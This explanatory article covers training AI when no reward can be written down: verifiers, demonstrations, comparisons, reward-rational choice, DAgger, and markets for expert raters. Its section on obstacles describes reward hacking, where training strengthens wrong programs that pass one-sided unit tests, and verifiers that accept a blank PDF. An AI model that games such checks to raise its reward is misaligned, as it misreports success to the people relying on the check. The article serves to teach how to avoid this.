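# Learning from Experts When the Reward Cannot Be Written Down: Demonstrations, Feedback and Reward Functions That Generalise

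## Why some targets cannot be written down as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns the outcome a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This method has produced programs that play Go better than any human, robots that walk, and language models that write working code. It requires someone to supply the scoring rule. In a board game, the scoring rule comes from the rules of the game. For much other work, such as tutoring a child or writing a good novel, nobody has managed to write a scoring rule that is both correct and possible for a computer to run. People who are good at such work can still demonstrate it or tell good work from bad, and a program can learn from their demonstrations and judgments instead.

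### The reinforcement learning loop

An invented example covers most of the vocabulary. A warehouse cart with a low battery is at a junction and can reach the charger in two steps by a short aisle or six by a long one. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the charger earns 10. The *situation* is what the cart can observe at a given moment, such as its position, and an *action* is one move. The *policy* is the cart's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it usually gives probabilities rather than one fixed choice. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the points. The *total return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, which is 10 − 2 = 8 by the short aisle and 10 − 6 = 4 by the long one.

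Suppose the cart starts by choosing each aisle half the time, which gives an expected return of 6. It makes some runs, compares the returns and shifts probability towards the aisle that did better. Once it takes the short aisle nine times in ten, its expected return is 7.6. The cart earns most of its points at the end of a run, but it chooses the aisle at the beginning. Tracing a late reward back to an early action is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. The cart's runs are *on-policy data*, which come from situations that the current policy produced, so they change as the policy changes. Once the cart stops using the long aisle, it learns nothing more about it and will not find out if somebody opens a shortcut there.

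For a language model the situation is the prompt, the action is the answer, and the policy is the model itself. Such a model can already write when reinforcement learning begins, and a reward for correct sums does not depend on whether the sentences around the sums stay readable. Trainers therefore often charge the model for moving away from its starting point. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, with the signs turned round so that larger is better, training maximises

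expected value of verify(y, y*) − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

where y is the model's answer, y* the reference answer, and verify an automatic check of one against the other. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved: take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and average over the answers that the new policy gives. The number β sets the price of moving. For the cart, the short aisle is worth 4 points more than the long one, and the best policy under the penalty takes it with odds of e^(4/β) to 1. At β = 1 that means 98% of the time and at β = 4 only 73%. The penalty protects what the starting policy did well at the cost of some reward, and it charges for good changes and bad ones alike.

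### What a verifier makes possible

A *verifier* is an automatic check of whether an output is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the usual ones, which are symbolic algebra and proof checkers in mathematics, unit tests in programming, database lookup for factual questions, and the final result in games. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a verifier returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. A system can therefore practise far more than any team of experts could mark. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on about 80 million mathematical statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). The statements were in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry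 2, DeepMind's geometry system, solved a fourth, and their combined score reached the silver-medal standard. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) records that two later Lean systems solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates.

The largest result so far is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked it out with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. This is direct evidence of what a verifier can check,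 but only indirect evidence of what training on verifiers can teach. Mathematicians also care whether a proof explains anything, and Lean has no test for that. The Fields medallist James Maynard found this proof "slightly unsatisfying" and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

Training effort has shifted toward tasks whose results a machine can verify. A product head at Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably under a quarter six months before. He added that the skills gained this way generalise only to a limited degree, which carries some weight because Scale AI sells training data and environments to AI companies. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that the researcher Andrej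 Karpathy expects work to be easier to automate the better a machine can verify it, and that he thinks writing and consulting lag behind code for that reason.

### Four obstacles

Some tasks have no check at all. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, imagine training a system to write a fantasy novel. A program can find the spelling mistakes, but a person has to read the whole book to give the learner a single score for its quality, so a learner that needs ten thousand attempts would need ten thousand readings. A language model's opinion of the book derives from human judgements in its training, so it belongs with the learned rewards discussed below and does not prove that the book is good.

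In other tasks, success is easy to check but very unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A starting policy that gets each step right half the time earns a reward about once in a million runs (2^20 = 1,048,576). The reward is written down correctly, but a learner that receives only zeros has nothing to learn from. If it first copies an expert and gets each step right nine times in ten, about one run in eight succeeds (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), and it can then improve by trial and error. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), using verifiers shifts the difficulty from estimating a reward based on noisy preferences to finding rare successes in a large space of answers.

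Hammering a nail is a physical example. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, shows clips from a 2017 experiment with a simulated hand. The policy that learned by trial and error alone gripped the hammer awkwardly, while the one that also had human demonstrations held it better. A few seconds of film are weak evidence, and an awkward grip does not mean the policy never succeeded, but the difference is consistent with the arithmetic.

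More often, there is a rule that anyone can run, but it measures something near the target. Public unit tests for computer programs are the standard example. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such checks as one-sided, because a failure is evidence that the program is wrong, while a pass means only that the tests found no faults. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 10 are correct. All 10 pass the tests, and so do 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Only 10 of the 28 passing programs (36%) are correct, but training strengthens all 28 alike. If wrong programs that pass are easier to write than correct ones, their share can grow. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A similar proxy in machine translation is BLEU, which scores how much a translation's wording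 overlaps with a reference translation. Leike and colleagues count it among the measures that produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

Building verifiers carefully reduces this problem but does not remove it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which deals with models that operate a computer through its screen, requires every verifier to return 0 in the task's initial state and 1 in a reference state where the task is complete. Suppose the instruction is to save an invoice as a PDF in the empty March folder, and the verifier looks for any PDF there. This verifier meets both conditions, but it would also accept a PDF of a blank page. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage that tests whether each verifier checks for what the instruction requires or merely matches the reference.

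Even formal proof leaves a gap of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with accompanying Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then showed that the code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but the proof Lean checked is not the one readers were given. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks of any such proof, including whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Answering that question takes a person who understands both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that training on a verifier can fail in only one way, when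 outputs pass the check without being correct. That is fair, but this one kind of failure includes every badly chosen proxy.

The last obstacle is that experts may recognise good work without being able to say what makes it good. Almost anyone can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, but nobody has written down a satisfactory rule for doing so in terms of pixels. Leike and colleagues find this example encouraging, because neural networks learned the distinction from labelled pictures. Science offers a harder example. Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* recalls that Copernicus's sun-centred model of 1543 predicted less accurately than Ptolemy's and was no simpler. Astronomers first measured stellar parallax, the apparent shift of the stars as the Earth moves, in 1838, long after they had settled on the better theory by a mixture of judgement and rules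 of thumb that nobody has managed to turn into a scoring rule. Hindsight makes the experts look a little better than they should, because the case for Copernicus was weak in 1543. The episode is therefore better evidence that their standard is hard to put into words than that they apply it reliably.

A task can meet several of these obstacles at once, and the fantasy novel probably meets all four.

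### Copying the policy or learning the reward

A learner can take either a policy or a reward function from an expert. The simplest way to copy the policy is *behaviour cloning*, supervised training to reproduce the actions in *demonstrations*, which are records of the expert doing the task. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning. The learner can instead train its own policy against a *learned reward*, a reward function derived from the expert's behaviour or judgements. Leike and colleagues describe this second route as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

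Copying an expert's policy and learning a reward function can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose an expert driver has always steered the warehouse cart down the short aisle, and one day a shelf falls across it. A policy copied from the driver still takes the short aisle and hits the shelf. A learner whose reward function still gives 10 for the charger and −1 for each step can work out that the long aisle now gives the highest total reward. Copying assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, while learning a reward function assumes that the same standard still applies when the correct action changes. The second assumption can fail too. The driver's record is equally consistent with a preference for the short aisle, and a reward function that encodes that preference also sends the cart into the shelf.

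Leike and colleagues base their case for learning the reward largely on the assumption that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. If the assumption holds, people can train systems to do tasks that people could not do themselves, whereas systems that follow demonstrations typically do not get far beyond the demonstrator. The assumption fails for bare yes-or-no questions, because judging the answer takes as much knowledge as giving it, although it helps to ask for an explanation as well.

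They also note that a policy that fails in new conditions can sometimes recover with further training if the learned reward is still intact. This condition is hard to meet, since they say unfamiliar situations are a worse problem for the reward model, the network that predicts the expert's judgements, than for the policy. Their successful examples in 2018 came from grid worlds, Atari games and motor control, which are very different from running a business. Copying the expert has the practical advantage of needing no reinforcement learning.

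### From advice to reward modelling

Researchers have wanted to instruct machines with more than commands since the early years of artificial intelligence. In November 1958 John McCarthy presented *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) at a symposium in Teddington, England. McCarthy and Minsky described the planned program, the advice taker, as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The adviser had to be able to put the relevant knowledge into sentences. In later work on robots, people only had to show what they knew. In 1997 Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal recorded a human handling a pendulum so that a robot arm could learn the task. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to derive a reward function from observed behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built *apprenticeship learning* on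 it in 2004, and with Adam Coates they later had a helicopter fly flips and rolls. By 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were asking even less of the human, who only had to say which of two pieces of behaviour looked better. In their agenda a year later, Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward from a user's feedback while the policy trains, and extending this to work too complex for the user to judge unaided. They were explicit that success was not guaranteed.

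### When to use a verifier and when to ask an expert

*What Broke & Why* sensibly recommends making the task verifiable if at all possible. The decision should also take into account the work involved, because the instruction, starting conditions and check must all agree, and *UI-Mate* describes writing such tasks by hand as expensive.

| The task | What to train on |
|---|---|
| A program can certify correct work, and the starting policy sometimes succeeds | The verifier alone |
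| A program can certify correct work, but the starting policy almost never succeeds | Demonstrations first, then the verifier |
| A program can catch some bad work but cannot certify good work | The check to reject failures, expert judgement for whatever passes |
| Experts can do the task, and conditions in use will resemble the demonstrations | A copy of the expert's policy, at least to begin with |
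| Experts can judge the result but no program can, or conditions will change | A learned reward, with fresh expert judgements as conditions change |

Many real requests are only partly verifiable. A user may want a summary that is under 200 words and fair to both parties, but a program can check only the length. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies such tasks by having a model mark each item on a checklist. Training on these marks raised scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, by up to 11.1 points. The experiment used instructions that a program could check, so it is stronger evidence about whether the marking works than about fairness or style.

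Averaging over a checklist reduces the effect of errors in marking single items, but it also rewards incomplete work. An answer that satisfies four of five items scores 0.8 even if it misses the essential one. If a program can check the essential item, the designer can give no reward to answers that fail it and use the expert's judgement to rank the rest.

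## Choosing what to ask the expert for

An expert's time costs money, and there are several ways to use it. Suppose a doctor is helping to train a medical chatbot, and a parent tells it that a child has had a fever for two days. The doctor could write the reply herself, fix a bad sentence in the chatbot's draft, choose the better of two drafts, or give one draft seven out of ten. She could also tell the chatbot to ask the child's age before it suggests a dose, or write a list of weighted criteria for every reply about fever.

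### Six kinds of input

| Input | What it tells the learner | What the expert must be able to do | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One course of action that the expert prefers to the alternatives | Do the task | High for each example | Slips or awkward controls make the example worse than the expert intended |
| Correction | A better action at a point the learner reached | Notice the mistake and supply the right action | Moderate, because the expert has to follow the learner's work | Misses mistakes that look plausible |
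| Comparison | Which of two outputs is better, but not by how much | Recognise better work | Low, but each answer carries at most one bit | Near-random choices between close options |
| Score | How good one output is | Hold a steady standard from one output to the next | Low for each answer | The scale drifts, often with the learner's progress |
| Advice in words | A rule that covers many situations | Say what matters | Low to give, high to interpret | Leaves out what seems obvious |
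| Written criteria | What counts, and how much, for a whole class of outputs | Foresee the cases and put the standard into words | High at first, low for each later output | Omits a criterion or gives it the wrong weight |

Demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and scores each concern particular pieces of work, while advice and written criteria concern features that many pieces of work share. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the difference between feedback on instances and feedback on features. The doctor's one sentence about the child's age can improve thousands of conversations, but the learner has to work out which ones. Corrections have a different advantage because they address the mistakes the learner makes. DAgger uses this advantage by repeatedly asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached.

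Many projects ask for comparisons by default, assuming that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback, including comparisons, in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and motorway driving. They generated the feedback from each environment's true reward function, trained a reward model on each kind, and then trained a policy on each learned reward. Other kinds of feedback matched comparisons and sometimes beat them. Descriptions, which stated the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions, generally did best. When they added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from scores and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those learned from descriptions.

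However, a program produced all of this feedback, in equal amounts of each kind. A doctor would find it hard to score a cluster of similar conversations, and the experiment doesn't account for what each kind of feedback would cost to collect. The results are a good reason not to assume that comparisons are best, but they provide little evidence about what to ask a person for.

### Reward-rational choice

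Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model that covers nearly everything an expert might do. The expert chooses from a set of options, and better options are more likely:

P(expert picks c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward of c′) over all options c′

The number β measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best. Her choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the reward is fixed.

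To use the model, a designer has to specify which options the expert had and what behaviour each option stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two drafts on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the replies the doctor could have written, which is why one demonstration can rule out more reward functions than one comparison. Advice takes more care to model, because the options are all the instructions the person could have given. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The model captures this by comparing the instruction with the alternatives.

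Written criteria come closest to what Jeon and colleagues call proxy rewards. An expert chooses criteria that give good results in the cases she has in mind, so they are good evidence about those cases and weaker evidence about others. If the doctor was thinking of schoolchildren when she wrote her fever criteria, the lack of a rule about newborns does not mean that they need no special treatment. A learner can stay uncertain about newborns if it treats the criteria as evidence about the reward, but not if it treats them as the reward itself.

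A single choice by the expert can change the learner's beliefs about the reward. Suppose the learner gives two candidate reward functions a probability of 50% each. The first scores a thorough reply 1 point higher than a brief one, and the second does the reverse. The doctor picks the thorough reply. At β = 2, a doctor with the first standard makes that choice with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%, and a doctor with the second makes it with probability 12%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first candidate rises to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. At β = 0.5, the same choice raises it only to 62%.

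Each further choice of a thorough reply multiplies the odds by e^β. After three such choices, the odds are e⁶ to 1 at β = 2 (a probability of 99.8%) and e^1.5 to 1 at β = 0.5 (82%). The odds multiply in the same way across different kinds of input, so a learner can combine a demonstration with a few comparisons, each with its own β.

The model depends on the designer's guess about which options the expert was choosing between. If a driver sends the warehouse cart down the long aisle because she doesn't know about the short one, a learner that assumes she knew about both will infer that she dislikes the short aisle. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this risk arises whenever the options are implicit, as they are in every demonstration.

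### Overrating the expert

The β in the formula is the designer's estimate, and it can be wrong. Suppose the doctor is tired and her real β is 0.5, but the learner assumes 2. After three agreeing choices, the learner assigns the favoured candidate a probability of 99.8%, when the evidence supports only 82%. In about 18 of every 100 such cases, it assigns near-certainty to the wrong reward function, and further training will optimise that function as if it were correct.

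Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved the general version of this result. As the assumed β rises, the learner concentrates its belief on fewer reward functions, and if the expert has made a mistake, the likelihood of the true one falls exponentially. The likelihood doesn't fall this way if the expert never makes mistakes, because the true reward function fits her choices as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. In the two-candidate example, guessing low means asking more questions. A learner that assumes β = 2 passes 99% confidence after three agreeing choices, while one that assumes β = 0.5 needs ten.

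It is better to measure β, and to measure it separately for each kind of input. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a reward function that the learner already knew and recording how well their choices followed it. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made it hard to demonstrate a path through a grid, while comparing two paths was easy. Using the measured β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations. It made less difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This was a very small test, but it is common for experts to find comparing easier than demonstrating. For example, a doctor with two minutes to spare will probably write a worse reply than the one she would choose from a pair.

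A single number such as β also cannot describe every kind of mistake. In simulations, fitting β helped when demonstrators were short-sighted but not when they misjudged how likely good and bad outcomes were. These misjudgements are consistently in one direction, and a learner that treats them as random will attribute the bias to the expert's values.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that keeps probabilities over reward functions can also work out which question would teach it the most. For each possible question it calculates how likely each answer is and how far that answer would move its probabilities, and then takes the average. Jeon and colleagues write this as

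expected information = average of log [P(answer | reward function) ÷ P(answer)]

where the average runs over the reward functions the learner still considers possible and over the answers that each would produce.

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, and one bit is enough to settle which of two equally likely candidates is correct. In the example, asking the doctor to choose between the thorough and the brief reply yields 0.47 bits at β = 2 and only 0.04 bits at β = 0.5. An answer from the reliable doctor therefore gives the learner about eleven times as much information, which gives some idea of how much more it is worth paying her. A choice between a sound reply and a dangerous one yields no information if both candidates score the sound reply higher by the same margin, however reliable the doctor is.

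The learner can use the same calculation to choose between kinds of input. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best input to request at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. With five queries of each kind in a small environment, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions. With unlimited queries the order reversed, because comparisons can rank any two courses of action, whereas demonstrations show only the best one.

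Larian and colleagues assume that the expert makes no errors. However, Ghosal and colleagues found that when the expert was unreliable, the learner got more information from comparisons than from demonstrations, even with the same β for both. An erratic demonstrator can do almost anything, and most of what she might do reveals little about the reward. A comparison can leave those options out. The usual practice of collecting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards is therefore sound only for experts who can do the task well.

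Underestimating β is also less safe when choosing what to ask for than when interpreting an answer. A learner that underrates how well people answer comparisons asks for too few of them. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, and the correct β mattered particularly for selecting the questions.

Jeon and colleagues leave the expert's time out of their calculations, although they note that it is easy to add. Suppose a demonstration yields 2 bits and takes the doctor 20 minutes, while a comparison yields 0.47 bits and takes one minute. The demonstration gives more information in total, but the comparison gives almost five times as much per minute.

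### Learning from live approval

The formula assumes that an expert's answer depends only on the options in front of her. This is not true of people who score a learner while it works, as researchers found with the first systems that learned from live human approval.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced one of these systems, TAMER, in 2009. A person watches the program act and signals approval or disapproval. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains, TAMER assumes that the trainer has an internal rule that gives each action in each situation −1, 0 or +1. The program learns to predict this signal and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the signals over a whole run, but TAMER does not, because a trainer who disapproves of a move has usually already considered where it leads. *A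 Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central theoretical contribution of this line of work is recognising that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

Garrett Warnell and colleagues later extended the method to programs that see only raw images. Because trainers rarely give feedback, the program in *Deep TAMER* (2017) stores each signal and learns from it many times. The trainers also did the task themselves, and the program outperformed them. This supports Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging can be easier than doing, although only for one task.

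Earlier in 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues had found that the scores people give depend on how well the learner is doing. A trainer may praise a robot for turning roughly towards a door on the first day and scold it for the same turn a week later. Suppose that turn is worth 4 points. A trainer used to seeing 2 points will praise it, while one used to seeing 6 will criticise it. A program that predicts approval from the action alone will average the two signals to zero.

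Their algorithm, COACH, presented in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), treats the signal as an estimate of the *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats what the current policy usually achieves. The turn's advantage is +2 at first and −2 later, so both signals are correct. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Jeon and colleagues handle the same problem by taking a punishment to mean that the trainer expected something better.

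A different 2015 system, by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, is also called COACH. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes it as using corrective advice, in which a person says whether the program should have done more or less of something, such as steering to the left. The person needs to know more to give this advice than to give approval, but the advice tells the program which way to change.

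### Hiring experts in 2025 and 2026

Companies that train language models now buy all of these inputs in bulk, mostly through intermediaries. Gold reports for CNN, in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, that Mercor, one of the largest intermediaries, has contracts with tens of thousands of people. Software engineers are in most demand, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law, and some experts earn hundreds of dollars an hour. An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, estimates that the business is worth at least $17 billion. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says it pays out more than $1 million a day and has annualised revenue of over $500 million. If both figures are about right, roughly 70% of the revenue goes to the experts.

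Experts are increasingly asked to write the criteria for grading a model's work. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor, asks a model questions based on her own cases, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a physician. Mercor's experts then grade the answers against a rubric they wrote with others in their field. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, describes the same arrangement for software tasks. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint for a model to practise in and may hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric for a good slide deck. The first version can reward the wrong behaviour and need repair. ChinaTalk estimates, partly from anonymous sources, that American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of such data to Chinese laboratories.

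Mathematicians supply corrections. An essay by circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes the work of a friend at Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI:

1. The friend gives a model a question with a single final answer.
2. The model, which has the answer, tries to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it.
3. He marks the first wrong line and writes the correct step.
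4. The model continues from there, and the two repeat the process until the reasoning is right, typically after three or four corrections.

Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but half of the worker's tasks were reviews of other people's questions at $25. If both kinds of task took equally long, he averaged $37.50 an hour. He earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly, a rule that steers people towards questions where a correction will teach the model something, much as an expected-information calculation would. Under this rule, workers can also earn money for a question with a wrong answer attached, since the model won't solve those quickly either. This is presumably one reason why other mathematicians have to approve each question. The essay describes one worker, so its figures may not be typical.

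OpenAI asks contractors for scores and written criticism. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from internal documents that hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. The summary is a sensible precaution because a rater who misunderstands the request is likely to prefer the wrong reply. The system hides usernames, and OpenAI says it filters out personal information but acknowledges that the filter can miss some.

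Hiring experts does not guarantee that the data they produce will draw on their expertise. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one young journalist said that his job of checking AI-generated videos for visual faults and inappropriate content used no journalism skills.

### Disagreement between experts

Mercor once hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier. Gold reports that they wrote jokes and rubrics, and that the project ran into trouble because people find different things funny. Foody concluded that the company needed experts who understood humour in different places. The story doesn't include how often the comedians disagreed, but it points to differences in taste as a problem that β cannot solve.

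Suppose 60% of comedians always prefer a dry joke and 40% always prefer a broad one. The dry joke then wins 60% of comparisons. If the learner assumes that all comedians share one standard, the formula fits this result as a group with β = 0.4 who think the dry joke is 1 point better. The learner infers a mild preference and a lot of carelessness, although every comedian is perfectly consistent and none has a mild preference. Collecting more ratings only increases its confidence in this inference.

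Asking some comedians the same question twice would show whether the disagreement comes from noise or from taste. If they contradict themselves, the ratings are noisy and collecting more will help. If each comedian repeats the same answer but they still disagree with one another, the designer has to decide whose taste the model should follow, or train it to ask about the audience. In medicine, consistent disagreement between experts may also mean that the question left something out, such as the child's age.

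### Raters who do not do the rating

Some contractors have AI do the rating for them. The original report is *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media on 22 September. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that a project can include more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor who admitted using it shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, says it removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published a rate, though one contractor said there were "tons" of cases among thousands of people.

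Other outlets added conflicting pay figures when they retold the story. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports pay above $50 an hour on some assignments, while People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* reports up to $50.

The document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and work that arrives too fast, and they must not tell the rater what made them suspicious. Most of these signs appear only in written comments. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicks on the chatbot's choice leaves almost no sign of this except speed.

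A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst reply, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose eight raters in ten pick the better reply 88% of the time, one picks at random, and one deliberately picks the reply they think is worse. The group still picks the better reply 77% of the time, which lowers β from 2 to about 1.2. A learner with the right β can compensate for that with more ratings.

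AI-assisted rating is harder to correct because the raters' errors are not independent. If three raters ask the same chatbot to compare the same two replies, the learner receives one opinion three times. At β = 2, the learner should assign 88% probability to that opinion being right, but it treats it as three independent opinions and assigns 99.8%. Hiring more raters who do the same thing increases the overconfidence. Mixing in comparisons with known answers catches people who click at random, but a chatbot will pass most of these checks. A more useful test is to include cases where experts are known to disagree with the chatbot, since a rater who sides with it every time is probably not adding their own judgement.

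## Copying demonstrations and correcting the copy

Behaviour cloning, the simplest use of demonstrations, works well while the policy stays close to situations the expert met. It starts to fail when the policy makes a mistake and reaches a situation the expert never met.

### Behaviour cloning step by step

1. Record the expert doing the task, and split the record into pairs of a situation and the expert's action in it.
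2. Train a policy to predict the action from the situation by minimising its prediction loss over all the pairs.
3. Run the policy. Each action it takes leads to the situation in which it has to choose the next one.

When the actions come from a fixed list, the usual choice is the log loss:

loss = sum over all pairs of log [1 ÷ probability that the policy gives to the expert's action]

A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 50%, and only 0.01 if it gives 99%. For quantities such as a steering angle, designers often use the squared difference from the expert's angle instead. This can produce bad actions when the expert responds to the same situation in different ways. If a driver passes a parked car on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the angle with the smallest squared error points straight at the car.

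Step 2 is ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to label photographs. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a policy's mistake changes the situation it faces next, which may be unlike any in the demonstrations. Researchers call this difference between the situations in training and those in use *distribution shift*.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the warehouse cart has to follow a line for 100 steps, and its policy errs on 1% of them. If the cart returns to the line at once after each error, it is off course for 1 step on average. If it never recovers, the first error spoils the rest of the run. The chance that it is still on course at step t is then 0.99^t, so the expected number of steps off course is

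sum of (1 − 0.99^t) for t = 1 to 100 ≈ 37

A cloned policy can come close to the extreme case of never recovering. If the expert always stayed on the line, the demonstrations contain no example of steering back to it.

The loss also grows faster than the length of the task. At an error rate of 0.1%, a cart that never recovers spends 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, nearly four times as many. Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound, which is given in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). If a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits, and each of the T steps costs at most 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10, about twice the cart's 4.9. On some tasks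 the excess cost does grow with the square of the length, so no bound that grows more slowly holds for every task.

A better bound holds if ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always undo an error with 3 extra steps, the bound for 100 steps and a 1% error rate is 3. If one error can send the cart down a staircase, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of the length.

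### DAgger

To get a low error rate in the situations a policy reaches, it helps to train the policy on those situations. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2011, does this. They named it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns from the record by behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy does the task, and the program records the situations it reaches.
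3. The expert gives the action that he or she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation runs.

The designer can also let the expert choose some of the actions in step 2 during the early rounds. Otherwise a poor first policy may fill the collection with situations that a better one would never reach.

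After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies does worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error rate any single policy of the chosen kind could achieve on all the collected data, so DAgger cannot make up for a kind of policy that is too simple to copy the expert. The proof assumes a well-behaved loss function and plenty of data in each round.

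Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. With behaviour cloning, extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained almost no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the action it would take in those positions, and later policies learned to jump.

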